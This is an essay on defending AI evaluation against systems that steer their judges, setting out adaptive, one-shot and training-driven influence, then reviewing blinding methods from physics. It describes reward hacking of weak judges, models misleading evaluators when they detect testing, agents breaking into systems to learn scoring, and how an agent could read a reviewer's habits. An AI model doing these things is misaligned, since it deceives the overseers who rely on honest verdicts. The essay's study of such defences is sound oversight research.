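# Delayed and Blinded Inspection as a Defense Against AI Systems That Steer Their Evaluators

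## What do delaying and blinding mean when people judge an AI system?

Delayed inspection and blinding both limit what passes between an AI system and whoever judges its work. In delayed inspection, the judge sees nothing until the work is over. Blinding withholds certain facts from the judge, such as which system produced the work or how it scored on an automatic test. Both ideas come from older practice in physics and medicine, where researchers hide results or treatments from themselves so that their hopes cannot bias their findings. AI systems add a further worry, because a system that can observe its judges may learn what pleases them and supply that instead of good work.

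### Runs, evaluators and verdicts

The systems in question are mostly AI agents. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) defines an agent as a general-purpose AI that pursues goals through many steps, adapting along the way and acting on its surroundings (for example, by creating files or handing tasks to other agents) with little or no human oversight. A run is one continuous stretch of such work on a task, from its start to its final output. Runs can be long. *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that Anthropic's model Claude spent 11 days, with limited human guidance, turning the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into code that a computer can check. Dozens of agents shared that job, and a 40-hour run by one coding agent is modest by comparison.

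The evaluator is the person or model that judges a run. Anthropic's guide for engineers, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, compares human experts, language models and automatic tests. Human experts set the standard of quality but are slow and expensive. Language models can grade open-ended work in bulk, but developers have to calibrate them against people. Automatic tests are fast, cheap and objective, but they tend to fail valid solutions that the tests' authors did not foresee, so an evaluator often treats the scores as one piece of evidence among several. According to *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (2026), language models sometimes replace human evaluation altogether, even though they can favour models similar to themselves and occasionally make up their own criteria.

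The evidence an evaluator sees matters as much as who the evaluator is. Anthropic distinguishes the transcript, the full record of what an agent wrote and did, from the outcome, the state of the world afterwards. A flight-booking agent may finish by saying that it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether the airline's database holds a reservation. An evaluator who reads only the final message is judging that message rather than the booking, and a system can improve its messages much more easily than its work.

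People use verdicts to approve work, as when an engineer accepts code or a company releases a product, and to train models. In training, a developer converts the verdict into a reward, a number that the training process pushes the model to increase. A mistaken reward changes the system that will do all the later work, whereas a mistaken approval lets through one bad piece of work.

### Three routes to an undeserved verdict

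Steering means changing the evaluator's verdict by some means other than doing the task better. This definition doesn't require intent, because a verdict can go wrong in the same way whether or not the system has anything like a plan to mislead. A rough test is to keep the work the same and vary everything around it. If the verdict changes, the cause is something other than the quality of the work.

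Adaptive influence is steering that uses the evaluator's reactions to choose the next move. For example, a candidate in an oral exam sees the examiner frown and reverses his answer mid-sentence. His mark goes up, even though he knows no more about the subject than before. To do this, he had to see the examiner's reaction and still have time to act on it.

One-shot influence works through the content of a finished output, and the system has no chance to react to the evaluator. Similarly, a job applicant never sees the reader's face but knows what such readers tend to like and writes accordingly. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) examined the extreme version, an "Oracle" AI that can only answer questions. They argued that even a perfectly confined Oracle affects the world through its answers, and that a sufficiently skilled one might use them to gain more control by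 feigning benevolence, bribing or blackmailing. They deliberately assumed the worst case, in which the Oracle has unlimited intelligence and gains most by escaping. A coding agent may be able to influence its evaluator just by attaching a confident summary to weak code.

The remaining route is training. If a teacher who is short of time gives high marks to long essays, her pupils will learn to write long essays, even if none of them means to fool her. *Revealing Behavioral Plasticity in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a training set-up in which the same thing can happen. A language model answered factual questions, and a second model, the judge, compared each answer with the known correct one. The answer earned a reward of 1 if the judge passed it and 0 otherwise. The paper warns that less capable judges may pass wrong answers that are excessively long. When they do, those answers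 earn the reward, and training makes the model more likely to produce them.

This third route requires no reaction during a run and no aim to deceive. It also produces the behavior that the other two routes use. A model that has been rewarded for long outputs will make its next output long, and that length acts as one-shot influence on an evaluator who has never dealt with the model before.

### A 40-hour run, inspected live, late or in part

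Suppose a company asks a coding agent to rebuild its website's login system. The old system lets in anyone who leaves the password field blank. (Anthropic's guide uses a similar flaw as a sample task.) The agent works for 40 hours, and a senior engineer decides whether the new code goes live.

Under live inspection, the evaluator sees outputs during the run, and the system can observe her reactions. At hour 5, the engineer reads a progress note and asks for more tests. At hour 12, she approves a large batch of changes within a minute, too quickly to have read it. At hour 20, she objects to a clumsy function name but misses the absent password check on the line below. Her responses help the agent do the job, but they also reveal that she counts tests, skims long batches, and notices names. Over the remaining 20 hours, that information could shape what the agent writes and where it puts the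 doubtful parts. The help can't be cleanly separated from the information about her, because the same comment often contains both.

Delayed inspection means that she sees nothing until the run has ended and its output can no longer change. The point after which nobody may alter the output is called the freeze, and here it comes at hour 40. She then reads the code, the tests and the agent's closing summary. Her reaction comes too late for the agent to respond to it in this run, which rules out adaptive influence. One-shot influence is still possible, because the summary, the code comments and the agent's choice of which tests to write all reach her intact. The drawback of delay is that if the agent misread the assignment at hour 2, she finds out 38 hours later.

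Masking concerns what the evaluator sees, where delay concerns when. It means hiding or disguising chosen facts while she works. The company might strip out the name of the model that wrote the code, hold back the agent's own summary, or keep the test score from her until she has written down an opinion. The agreed step at which she learns the hidden facts is the unblinding. Masking combines with either timing:

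| Arrangement | What the engineer sees during the 40 hours | What she sees afterwards | What the agent can react to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live inspection | Code, progress notes, test scores | The finished work with all scores | Her comments, approvals and silences |
| Live inspection with masking | Code, without the model's name or the scores | The finished code; the hidden facts after her verdict | Her comments, approvals and silences |
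| Delayed inspection | Nothing | The finished code, the summary and the scores | Nothing from her |
| Delayed inspection with masking | Nothing | The finished code; the hidden facts after her verdict | Nothing from her |

"Nothing from her" rules out only feedback from the engineer herself. A coding agent normally still runs automatic tests as it works, and it needs to. If the engineer will base her verdict mainly on those same tests, the agent has been able to preview it throughout the 40 hours she was absent.

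A delay protects only one run at a time, so it also matters where each run begins and ends. *I Let Agents Run Eight Repos for Five Months* (Holloran, 2026) describes a small computer in Holloran's home that starts an unattended session of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, five times a day. The agent repairs failing builds and adds features across eight of his software projects. He reviews and accepts its proposed changes, and the next run picks up whatever changed. The agent has no reviewer to watch during a session, but after five months the files it works on contain a long record of what he accepted. This doesn't imply that his agents steer him, but aرies of short runs with a review after each is close to live inspection with a lag of a few hours.

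### Electrons do not watch the physicist

In physics, a blind analysis is a measurement made without looking at the answer, according to Roodman's *Blind Analysis in Particle Physics*. It guards against experimenter's bias, which Roodman defines as an unintended influence on a measurement towards earlier results or theoretical expectations. *Statistical Issues in Neutrino Physics Analyses* (2016) traces the danger to the experimenters' own, perhaps subconscious, wish for a particular result. The threat therefore comes entirely from the analyst. Frank Dunnington, who in 1932 measured a property of the electron while keeping one angle in his apparatus secret from himself, wrote that one "cannot, of course, alter or change natural phenomena" but can look for the corrections that shift a result in the desired direction (quoted in Klein and Roodman, *Blind Analysis in Nuclear and Particle Physics*).

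An electron behaves the same way no matter who measures it or what result they hope for. In *Blind Analyses*, a talk to fellow physicists, Oser (2010) contrasted this passive subject with the patient in a medical trial, where researchers blind both doctor and patient because either can be influenced without noticing.

Like a patient, an AI system can react to being judged, and it probably does so more than a patient would. Bengio and colleagues report a small number of studies in which models recognised that they were being evaluated and produced outputs that misled evaluators about the models' abilities or training objectives. As of October 2025, that evidence came mostly from laboratory settings. In July 2026, however, agents being tested at OpenAI broke into another company's systems, and the independent evaluator METR concluded that they did so mainly to learn how the test was scored.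 Developers also routinely use verdicts to train models, whereas few patients have spent their lives earning rewards from doctors' verdicts.

This limits what one can borrow from physics. Klein and Roodman insist that blind analysis solves only one problem, the experimenter's influence on the measurement. AI evaluators have that problem too, since an engineer may have a favourite supplier and a language model acting as judge may rate outputs from related models more highly. Removing the model's name from the code addresses these biases as Dunnington's hidden angle addressed his. Blinding was never meant to deal with a subject that can work out what the analyst is thinking.

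### Hiding the facts and hiding the judge

The best early study of a subject that reads its judge is the psychologist Oskar Pfungst's *Clever Hans*, about a horse that appeared to do arithmetic by tapping his hoof. Klein and Roodman, as well as Oser, open their accounts of blinding in physics with Hans, but he is if anything a better parallel for AI evaluation. Pfungst found that the questioner leaned forward very slightly after posing a problem, and the horse began to tap. When the count reached the right number, the questioner unknowingly gave a tiny upward jerk of the head, and the horse stopped. A correct answer earned bread or a carrot. This is a pure case of adaptive influence, sustained by rewards for approved answers and requiring no one to intend a deception.

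Pfungst disrupted the effect in two ways. In one set of tests, he showed a card with a number on it only to the horse, Hans, so the questioner didn't know the answer. Hans tapped correctly in 8% of these 49 tests, compared with 98% of 42 tests in which the questioner knew the number. In another set, Pfungst used large blinders to block the horse's view of the questioner. Hans was right in 6% of the 35 tests in which he certainly could not see the questioner and in 89% of the 56 in which he could.

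The percentages are nearly the same, but the interventions differ, and each corresponds to one of the two defences. Hiding the number from the questioner is masking. The horse could see him, but he didn't know the answer, so his head movements could not reveal it. Putting blinders on the horse corresponds to delayed inspection, because the questioner knew the answer but the horse could not see his reactions while it was still answering.

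Either delay or blinding was enough with Hans, because the questioner's reactions could reveal only one fact, the number. The engineer's case is harder because her reactions can also reveal her habits, patience and taste. Hiding the model's name and the test score from her doesn't remove these, so during a live run she will still show the agent that she skims long batches. Delay keeps the agent from seeing these traits during the run, but a persuasive summary at hour 40 can sway her as much as ever, and so can her own preferences.

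Accounts differ on whether an evaluator can suppress the cues. Oser told his audience that Pfungst tried and failed, but Pfungst himself reports that the horse made mistakes when the questioner deliberately held the movements back. Someone who knows the signals can apparently withhold them, though hardly anyone knew them. People who hadn't learned what to look for never saw Pfungst move when they watched him work with the horse.

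When hiding is incomplete, tests that were not blind can be counted as blind. Before Pfungst got his large blinders, the horse's owner, Wilhelm von Osten, supplied small ones, and Hans kept straining to see around them. In 39 of 108 tests, nobody could tell whether he had succeeded, and he answered correctly in 72% of those. Von Osten counted the doubtful tests as blind, which made it appear that Hans was right about half the time without seeing his questioner, and a Berlin newspaper reported that the horse could answer in blinders. In the 40-hour run, the agent could similarly learn about the review from an automatic notice that it has begun, a log showing which files the engineer opened, or a test that she reruns at hour 30 on a server the agent can read.

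## How do physicists hide results from themselves?

Physicists blind an analysis to keep an honest analyst from unintentionally biasing it. A measurement involves many small decisions about which data to keep, which corrections to apply and when to stop checking. If the analyst can see the result while making these decisions, it can influence them. Blinding hides only enough information to prevent this, so she can still do the analysis.

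### Two ways to bias an honest measurement

A particle detector records far more events (single collisions or decays) than anyone wants to study, so analysts pick out the interesting ones with selection rules called cuts. A cut might keep only events above a certain energy. Often a wide range of thresholds would work equally well, but the result shifts a little from one to the next because each lets in a slightly different set of random events. An analyst who watches the result while choosing a threshold can, without meaning to, settle on the one that gives the number she expected.

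A small bias in tuning can create a false signal. Klein and Roodman imagine 2,500 background events, which merely resemble the signal, in the region where a new particle might appear. The analyst applies ten cuts, each of which should keep 90% of the events, so about 872 should survive, give or take 30. If tuning makes each cut keep 1% more events than it should, the excess compounds to 10.5%, or about 91 events. That is three times the expected random variation, enough for physicists to start talking about evidence of something new, even though all the events are background. Reaching an average of 1% does take hard tuning or a lucky initial fluctuation.

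Searches for very rare events leave even more room for bias. They may end with a handful of candidates, and an analyst who examines each one can nearly always find something odd about it. She can then overlook the oddity if she hopes for a discovery, or devise a cut that removes the event if she hopes to rule one out.

Experimenters may also stop looking for errors in their apparatus and calculations too soon, because they have no rule for when to stop. Between 1930 and 1940, four measurements of the speed of light came out about 17 kilometres per second too low, although they used different techniques. The physicist R. T. Birge suspected that an investigator looks for errors until his result is close to the accepted value, and then stops. Klein and Roodman think this stopping bias is probably the most common kind of bias in nuclear and particle physics. An engineer who looks for bugs only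 until the tests pass is exposed to the same bias.

Physicists can usually estimate the effect of a faulty instrument and widen their stated error to cover it, but they have no way to estimate how much their own hopes affected where they set a threshold. Klein and Roodman therefore want to prevent experimenter's bias rather than correct for it.

### Do old measurements show the bias?

To test whether this happens, Klein and Roodman re-examined four quantities that physicists have measured many times: the lifetimes of the neutron and the short-lived kaon, the mass of the lambda particle, and a ratio that describes how neutrons decay. They checked whether the old measurements were closer to the average published at the time or to the much better value available in 2004.

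Klein and Roodman used chi-squared, which takes each measurement's distance from a reference value in units of that measurement's stated error, then adds up the squares. If the stated errors are right and the reference value is true, the total should be near the number of measurements, here about 83. It was 131.2 around the old averages and 249.7 around the modern values. The old results were therefore closer to what people already believed than to what turned out to be right. They call the effect "not striking" and admit that they chose quantities selectively.

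Golub (2023), in *Blind analysis in Physics experiments*, explains the same plots differently. He points out that the dramatic shifts in value coincide with large improvements in accuracy, which suggests that a new technique had arrived. If everyone before the switch used a method with the same undiscovered flaw, their results would cluster around the wrong value regardless of what anyone hoped to find. The plots can't show whether bias or a shared flaw caused the clustering. Klein and Roodman had already listed shared techniques as a possible explanation, so they and Golub hardly disagree on this point.

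Agreement that is too close is a different kind of evidence. Roodman examined measurements of the ratio of the lifetimes of two B mesons, which are heavy, short-lived particles. Their chi-squared was 4.5, where 13 would be typical, and chance alone would produce agreement that close only 1.5% of the time. A change of technique doesn't explain this. Overcautious error estimates might, since physicists tend to be cautious and doubling every stated error cuts chi-squared to a quarter.

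All of this supports only a reasonable suspicion. Golub concludes that blinding is "overkill" for a problem that may not exist. Klein and Roodman think the possibility of bias is enough to justify blinding, because modern experiments are so expensive to repeat that a biased result may stand for years. Who is right depends largely on how burdensome blinding is, which varies from one design to the next.

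### Hiding a number, a region or a count

The simplest design hides one number that the final calculation needs, as Dunnington did with his angle. He had his machinist set it close to 340 degrees, but not exactly there, and measured the true value only when he was ready to publish. Until then he could still study every correction and look for faults, because none of that work required the exact angle.

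In 1985 a group at the University of California, Irvine, did something similar in a test of Newton's law of gravity. The experimenters knew one of the masses only to within 1%, and someone outside the group kept the exact figure. They were looking for deviations as small as one part in 10,000, about a hundred times smaller than that uncertainty. They published their blind result and later an improved one. Golub takes this as a case of publishing an analysis known to be wrong just because it was blind. That seems harsh, since Klein and Roodman describe later improvements rather than an error the group knew about, and they also say there is no reason to publish a result known to be wrong.

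A search for a rare event needs another approach, because its result is a count. Around 1990, physicists on the E791 experiment at Brookhaven National Laboratory looked for kaons decaying into a muon and an electron, which the standard theory of particles did not predict. They knew what energy and momentum such a decay would have, so they hid all events in that region, called the signal box. They tuned their cuts on the events outside the box and opened it only when the cuts were final. The box was empty, and they reported an upper limit on how often the decay can happen.

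The signal box hides the candidate events and leaves everything around them open to study. It works only if the team knows in advance where the signal should be and can use data from outside the box to estimate how much background to expect inside it. Teams usually hide a somewhat larger region than they need so that they can adjust the final boundaries without looking inside.

The obvious drawback is that something unexpected may sit in the box for a long time. Klein and Roodman quote the physicist Burt Richter, who was once looking for a rare decay of the pion. An earlier experiment had set a limit of about one in a million, so his team concentrated on reducing background. Then they heard that physicists at CERN, the European laboratory, had seen the decay at about one in ten thousand. He checked the relevant data, and "the signal was right there". Golub presents this as a case of blinding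 hindering an experiment, but in the quotation Richter describes a team that trusted an old limit and didn't look, and he doesn't mention blinding. A closed box could still have the same effect.

Physicists counting a plentiful signal can instead hide the true count by adding and removing events. The Sudbury Neutrino Observatory (SNO) in Canada detected neutrinos from the sun partly through the neutrons they knock loose. For its second measurement, the team let into the data an unknown number of extra neutrons, which came from cosmic rays and looked almost identical to the real ones. With this step alone, the analysts would have known that the true count could not exceed the one they saw, so an unexpectedly low count might have led them to look for only one kind of error. The team therefore also removed an unknown share of all events, between 20% and 40%. The analysts could examine the full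 set of realistic data, but could not work out the true count from the total. Once the team had restored the true data, the measurement came to 4.90 million neutrinos per square centimetre per second, against 5.09 million the first time. The difference was well within the stated errors, and the blinding had prevented anyone from steering the second result towards the first.

### What a secret offset leaves visible

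When physicists measure a single quantity precisely, they usually hide the result with a secret offset, an unknown constant that the computer adds to the result before displaying it. Suppose three teams analyse the same data, and earlier experiments suggest the answer is about 15. The teams should agree with one another to within 0.4.

| Team | True result (hidden) | Shown with separate offsets | Shown with a common offset |
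|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12.0 | 20.3 | 43.6 |
| B | 12.3 | 65.2 | 43.9 |
| C | 14.1 | 7.7 | 45.7 |

In an open analysis, team C would seem to have done best because its 14.1 is closest to the expected 15, so A and B would probably look for mistakes and C would not. When the same hidden offset of 31.6 is added to every result, nobody can tell who is close to 15. The teams can see only that A and B differ by an acceptable 0.3 and that C is 1.8 above B, which is too much. Now C has to look for the mistake. If it finds that it applied one correction twice, and fixing this lowers its displayed value to 43.8, the three results agree, but nobody knows yet whether they agree on 12 or on 15.

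Subtraction cancels the offset, so every check that relies on differences still works. Separate offsets prevent only comparisons between teams, so Team C can still compare its own results before and after the repair. Its result falls from 7.7 to 5.8, and the drop is 1.9 in either column.

An experiment called KTeV pioneered the method in a study of kaon decays, where two earlier measurements disagreed. The physicists wanted to measure a quantity to within one or two parts in 10,000, and the program drew the hidden constant from a spread of about 60 parts in 10,000. In some cases it also secretly reversed the sign of the result, so that the analysts couldn't tell whether a correction had moved the true value up or down. KTeV had to remove the hidden sign early to assess its errors fully, which Golub cites as proof that overzealous blinding obstructs that work. The hidden sign did obstruct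 it, but the hidden constant stayed in place until a week before the team announced its result, so the episode better supports limiting what is hidden than abandoning blinding.

A graph can reveal a result even when the number is hidden. The BABAR experiment in California was measuring a difference in behavior between B mesons and their antimatter counterparts. An offset concealed the numerical result, but anyone who plotted the two kinds of decay side by side could see the difference. The team first disguised the plots by flipping one of the curves and shifting both along the time axis. Later it simply plotted both kinds together without distinguishing them, which hid the difference but still let the team check the analysis.

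### Several catalogues and partial releases

Sky surveys can also disguise the data themselves. The Kilo-Degree Survey, which studies how gravity distorts the images of distant galaxies, gave its analysts several versions of its catalogue of galaxy shapes, only one of them true. The analysts ran the same procedure on every version and got several answers. They could inspect the galaxies, test their software and compare methods within each version, but they didn't know which answer was the true one. This hides less than an offset drawn from a wide range, because the true answer is always one of the few that the analysts see.

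In partial release, a team develops its whole analysis on a small, openly labelled part of the data and then applies it, unchanged, to the rest. LIGO, the American gravitational-wave observatory, used 10% of its data for this in one search and left that part out of the final result. An analyst who tunes her selection criteria to a random bump in the 10% gains nothing, since the bump is unlikely to recur in the other 90%. But she has seen a rough version of the answer, so partial release does little to prevent stopping bias. The sample must also resemble the rest of the data. A sample taken in the daytime is no use if the detector behaves differently at night.

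Blinding rarely stops physicists from monitoring their equipment. In MiniBooNE, a neutrino experiment, they could examine low-level detector information for all the data because it revealed nothing about the result. Klein and Roodman stress that blinding is meant to keep the result from influencing the analysis, not to keep people from looking at data.

They also note that none of their techniques, and perhaps no blind technique, suits an analysis in which people accept or reject events by inspecting them one at a time. This limitation matters a great deal for judging AI systems, because an engineer reading an agent's code is doing this sort of work. A test score is a number that one can hide or shift, but she has to read the code to form an opinion of it.

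### The muon experiment at Fermilab

The most elaborate recent scheme comes from the Muon g-2 experiment at Fermilab, near Chicago. A muon is a heavier relative of the electron. In a magnetic field, its spin axis turns slightly faster than its direction of travel, and physicists use the difference to calculate a property called the magnetic anomaly. Theorists can predict the anomaly very precisely, so a mismatch between prediction and measurement might point to undiscovered particles. An earlier experiment at Brookhaven had found a mismatch of about 3.5 standard deviations, so everyone at Fermilab already knew of a result they might hope or fear to find again.

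The blinding began in the hardware. A frequency is a number of turns divided by the time they take, and the experiment measured that time with a master clock that nominally ticked 40 million times a second. Albahri, Anastasi and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement of the anomalous precession frequency of the muon*, explain that two Fermilab staff outside the collaboration detuned this clock to a secret rate between 39.997 and 39.999 million. Analysts who assumed 40 million would get a frequency between 25 and 75 parts per million too high. That range was about 400 times as wide as the experiment's final uncertainty of 0.127 parts per million.

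The physicists still needed to know that the clock was steady. They mixed its signal with that of a second blinded clock and monitored the difference, which would reveal a drift in either clock without revealing the secret rate.

Software added another layer of blinding. In the analysis of the first data, from 2018, each team chose a phrase, and a standard program converted it into an offset, nearly always within 24 parts per million in either direction. The same phrase always produced the same offset, so a team could repeat its work without learning what the offset was. Because each team had its own offset, none could drift towards another's result. *Final Report on the Measurement of the Positive Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment* (Aguillard, Albahri and colleagues, 2026) describes five teams working this way on the data from 2021 to 2023, using four methods to reconstruct what the detectors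 recorded.

The teams then unblinded in stages. Each team first completed its analysis, including its error estimates, and submitted the details for independent review. After that, all the teams switched to one common offset, which was still unknown to them. This relative unblinding let them compare results, as in the last column of the table above, while the actual frequency remained hidden. If two teams had disagreed, they would have had to resolve the disagreement without knowing whose result was closer to the theoretical prediction.

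Last, after deciding to publish, the collaboration fully unblinded the result by removing the common offset and learning the clock's true frequency. According to *Status of the Fermilab Muon g-2 Experiment* (Girotti, 2022), the decision that the analysis was ready had to be unanimous, and until then only the two outsiders knew the frequency. The final value of the anomaly, from all six years of data, is 0.001165920705, with an uncertainty of 127 parts per billion.

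The experiment is a good test of Golub's complaint that blinding can severely inhibit the search for errors. Aguillard and colleagues compared the frequencies measured at 24 detector stations around the ring. Before they corrected for the way the muons circulate in bunches, the values varied in a wave from station to station, with a chi-squared of 64.5 where about 23 would be normal. After the correction, chi-squared fell to 19.5. They could spot this fault and confirm the correction without knowing the true frequency, because the secret clock rate shifted all 24 values together.

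The collaboration also found three problems that affected its earlier results: a slight sag in the detectors' electronics, lingering magnetic fields from a pulsed magnet, and a sign error in one correction. Correcting them shifted the 2018 result by 50 parts per billion and the next result by 98. The physicists finalised the corrections before unblinding the new data. They could see how the corrections moved the earlier results, which were public, but not whether those results moved closer to the new one.

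Golub's objection still has some force. An absurd answer is one of the best clues that something has gone wrong, and a secret offset hides that clue until the end. The Fermilab scheme compensates with rival teams, several methods and years of cross-checks, which a small group would find hard to copy.

### A planted signal at LIGO

In blind injection, a few people add a false signal to real data, and the analysts must treat it as genuine until told otherwise. The analysts can see all the data and run every check, but they don't know whether a signal they find is real.

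LIGO had a particular need for this. Its detectors look for tiny changes in the distance between mirrors about 4 kilometres apart, and for years they found nothing. According to estimates in *Gravitational Waves* (Riles, 2013), the first generation of detectors could expect to see a merger of two neutron stars at most about once in five years, and perhaps only once in several thousand. A team that has never seen a real signal gets no practice in recognising one, and may become so used to false alarms that it dismisses a real one.

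In September 2010 a small team planted a signal resembling one from the merger of two compact stars or black holes. The analysts noticed it quickly and nicknamed it the "Big Dog" because it seemed to come from the direction of the constellation Canis Major. They knew that someone might be planting signals, but not whether this signal was planted. For about six months they checked the detectors, estimated how likely noise was to produce such an event, and drafted a paper announcing a discovery. In March 2011 the collaboration met to open a sealed envelope and learned that the signal had been planted.

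Unlike an offset, which protects a result, an injection tests the people and procedures that produce one. This one tested everything from the mirrors to the wording of the paper, and the analysts passed by treating the event as a serious candidate. One success doesn't show how often they would miss a fainter signal. Hundreds of people also spent months working on a fake signal.

In a blind test, analysts must not be able to tell a planted signal from a real one. *Validating gravitational-wave detections* (Biwer, Barker and colleagues, 2016) describes how LIGO later injected openly announced test signals by pushing on a mirror with laser light. The push mimics a passing wave closely but not perfectly, and the difference matters at high frequencies. During the upgraded observatory's first run, some long-lasting injections cut out unexpectedly, and each interruption could produce a burst of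 high-frequency disturbance. In a blind test, such a flaw could reveal to an alert analyst that the signal was artificial. The equipment also records what it injects, so a blind test would have to hide that record from the analysts.

Biwer and colleagues report that LIGO ran no blind injections during that first run, when it made the first direct detections of gravitational waves, and planned none for later runs. It kept using announced injections to check its instruments and software. After detecting a candidate, the team could inject similar signals repeatedly and see whether the analysis recovered them correctly.

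### Choosing what to hide

Klein and Roodman's main advice is to hide as little as possible. Dunnington concealed one angle, which hardly hindered his work. KTeV's extra hidden sign interfered with necessary work, and the team had to drop it. The hidden amount also has to be large enough to cover the range of expected values, or the analysts could guess the approximate result.

A team should decide beforehand what it will do if the unblinded result looks wrong. Suppose the signal box contains obvious background that a forgotten cut would have removed. The team may keep those events and accept a weaker result, or apply the cut late and work out how this affects the statistics. Either is defensible, as long as the team states in the published paper which cuts it made after unblinding. Klein and Roodman also suggest that a wider group approve the unblinding, so that the analysts don't decide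 alone when they have checked enough.

The Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI) maps millions of galaxies to study how the universe expands. To hide the result from its analysts, the DESI team shifted the galaxies' recorded redshifts, which measure how much their light has been stretched and indicate their distance. The shifts had to change the final answer by a hidden amount, leave the usual checks for errors intact, and disturb the data so little that the analysts could keep exactly the same method once they received the true catalogue. The team tested the scheme on simulated catalogues, where they already knew the right answer, before relying on it for real galaxies.

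## How has blinding gone wrong in physics?

Blinding sometimes fails because a team carelessly uncovers the result it had hidden. More care would prevent these accidents, but not the failures that happen when everyone follows the rules. In some of those, blinding also hides a fault that the analysts needed to see. In others, the fault was already in the data before anyone blinded them.

Several of the best-documented cases come from surveys of weak gravitational lensing. Matter between Earth and a distant galaxy bends the galaxy's light, stretching its image by a few percent at most. Galaxies' shapes naturally vary much more than that, so astronomers average over millions of galaxies to calculate S8, a measure of how clumpy the matter in the universe is. *KiDS-Legacy* (Wright, Stölzner et al., 2025) notes that all but one of the earlier lensing surveys had found a lower S8 than the cosmic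 microwave background, the oldest light in the universe, would predict. A team starting a new measurement therefore knows which result would agree with earlier surveys and which would remove the conflict with the microwave background.

### A calibration step that removed the mask

The Dark Energy Survey photographs galaxies from a telescope in Chile. Zuntz, Sheldon and colleagues (2017), in *Dark Energy Survey Year 1 Results*, describe two catalogues of galaxy shapes from its first year, one with 34.8 million objects and the other with 21.9 million. Independent programs produced the catalogues from the same images. To hide the result, the team rescaled every galaxy's elongation by the same secret factor between 0.9 and 1.1. In a companion paper, Troxel, MacCrann and colleagues (2017) measured S8 from the survey with an uncertainty of 3.5%, so a change of up to 10% was large enough to disguise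 the answer.

The catalogues also needed calibration. Programs that measure the shapes of faint, blurry galaxies get the average stretching wrong by a roughly constant factor, and noise alone typically causes an error of about 10% if uncorrected. The team meant to calibrate the shapes before applying the secret factor, but it did these steps in the opposite order.

Suppose the true average stretching is 2.00%, a program measures it as 1.84%, and the secret factor is 1.06. In the right order, calibration raises 1.84% to 2.00%, and the secret factor then raises that to 2.12%, which the analysts see. In the wrong order, the secret factor raises 1.84% to 1.95%, and calibration then corrects that to the true 2.00%. Calibration removes any constant factor, so it removed the secret factor along with the program's own error. A trace of the disguise survived in the real catalogues because the rescaling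 was not quite a simple multiplication.

Nobody noticed the mistake because the two programs' calibrations contained equivalent versions of it, so the catalogues still agreed. If only one calibration had contained it, the catalogues could have differed by as much as 10%. The team estimated its calibration uncertainties at 1.3% and 2.5%, so someone would probably have questioned a gap that large. Comparing two independent analyses is normally a good way to catch errors, but it can't catch an error they share.

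The mistake was found during the later work on S8, after the team had frozen the catalogues and finished testing them. Whoever found it didn't tell the full analysis team, so most members remained effectively blind. As a second layer of blinding, the survey shifted the final results by a hidden amount in all plots, so nobody could compare them with earlier measurements. Zuntz and colleagues reported the error in their paper, promised to correct it in the next analysis, and concluded that it could not have caused any bias.

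That conclusion is probably right but slightly too strong, because a few people did know. Before the discovery, the analysts saw nearly true shapes but believed they were disguised. An analyst who thinks a number may be 10% off has little reason to be pleased or worried by it, so the belief gave some protection even without the disguise. The design was sound, but the team carried it out badly, and the second layer limited the damage. A trial on simulated galaxies, like the one the DESI team ran, would probably have exposed the mistake, because the masked answer would have matched the true one when it should have differed.

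### Old data as an answer key

Blinding can also fail through work unrelated to the main result. The Kilo-Degree Survey (KiDS) hides its true shape catalogue among two false ones, which can move S8 by up to two standard deviations. The true catalogue is equally likely to give the highest, middle or lowest value. This blinding is at risk because other records of the same galaxies exist. *KiDS-1000 catalogue* (Giblin, Heymans and colleagues, 2020) had already presented shapes for 21 million galaxies across 1,006 square degrees of sky, and the final catalogue, KiDS-Legacy, covers that area and more.

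An astronomer might compare a galaxy's old shape with its new one to check, for example, whether the new software has introduced an error in one corner of the sky. Over many galaxies, the same comparison could also show which of the three new versions fits the old data best. Wright and colleagues warn that such comparisons can lead to unblinding, and they limited their use of them. This is a weakness in the design, because the blinding works only as long as people avoid an ordinary and useful check.

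Another lensing survey, using the Hyper Suprime-Cam on the Subaru telescope, guarded against a similar leak between its teams. Hamana, Shirasaki and colleagues (2019), in *Cosmological constraints from cosmic shear two-point correlation functions*, explain that each team received its own set of three catalogues, disguised by two encrypted numbers. One number differed from team to team, and only the team's leader could decrypt it and remove it before the analysis. Anyone who opened another team's file by mistake could not usefully compare it with their own. A "blinder-in-chief" controlled the other number, so even the team's leader couldn't remove the whole disguise.

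### A fault that blinding made harder to find

Blinding caused problems for KiDS-Legacy when the data turned out to contain a real fault. Lensing stretches images in patterns that run around concentrations of matter or point towards them. It should produce almost no swirling patterns, which astronomers call B-modes, so a clear B-mode signal means something other than lensing has distorted the shapes. Analysts can run this test while blind because it doesn't require knowing S8. The team had decided in advance to accept the data only if the probability of chance alone producing B-modes at least as strong as those measured was above 1%. The catalogue clearly failed this test early in the blinded analysis.

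The team first considered whether the test had failed only because the larger survey made it more sensitive. It repeated the test on only the area that the previous catalogue had covered, and the new data still failed. It then looked for problems in the model of the telescope's blurring, the error estimates and the shape measurements, checking separately by sky position, camera position and galaxy type. None of these checks explained the signal.

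The cause turned out to be much earlier in the processing. The survey takes several exposures of each patch of sky, and the program that measures shapes treats them as perfectly aligned. In some places they were slightly misaligned, which made galaxies there appear stretched.

The team mapped the misalignment and tried removing the worst areas under increasingly strict limits. It settled on a limit of 0.22 arcseconds, about the width of one camera pixel. This removed 46.6 square degrees of sky and about 4% of the galaxies. The B-mode test figure rose to 4%, above the required 1%.

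Adjusting a cut until a test passes is risky even for a blinded team. Removing data makes any test less sensitive, so the B-modes might have seemed to disappear only because fewer galaxies were left. To check this, the team shuffled the shapes of the removed areas among the survey's 1,347 tiles, so that the cut removed the same total area but had nothing to do with misalignment. The test still failed, which is good evidence that the original cut removed a real fault. The original cut also made little difference to the final answer. For cuts near the chosen limit, a parameter closely related to S8 moved by at most 0.36 standard deviations compared with no cut, and the shifts were similar in all three versions of the catalogue.

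Wright and colleagues write that their blinding "acted to hamper the diagnosis of subtle systematic effects". Comparing the new shapes directly with older ones would have been extremely useful for finding a fault confined to certain parts of the sky, but the analysts mostly had to work with averages over the whole survey, which obscure such a fault. This example of Golub's complaint about blinding is better documented than most of his own examples, because the complaint comes from the people who designed the analysis.

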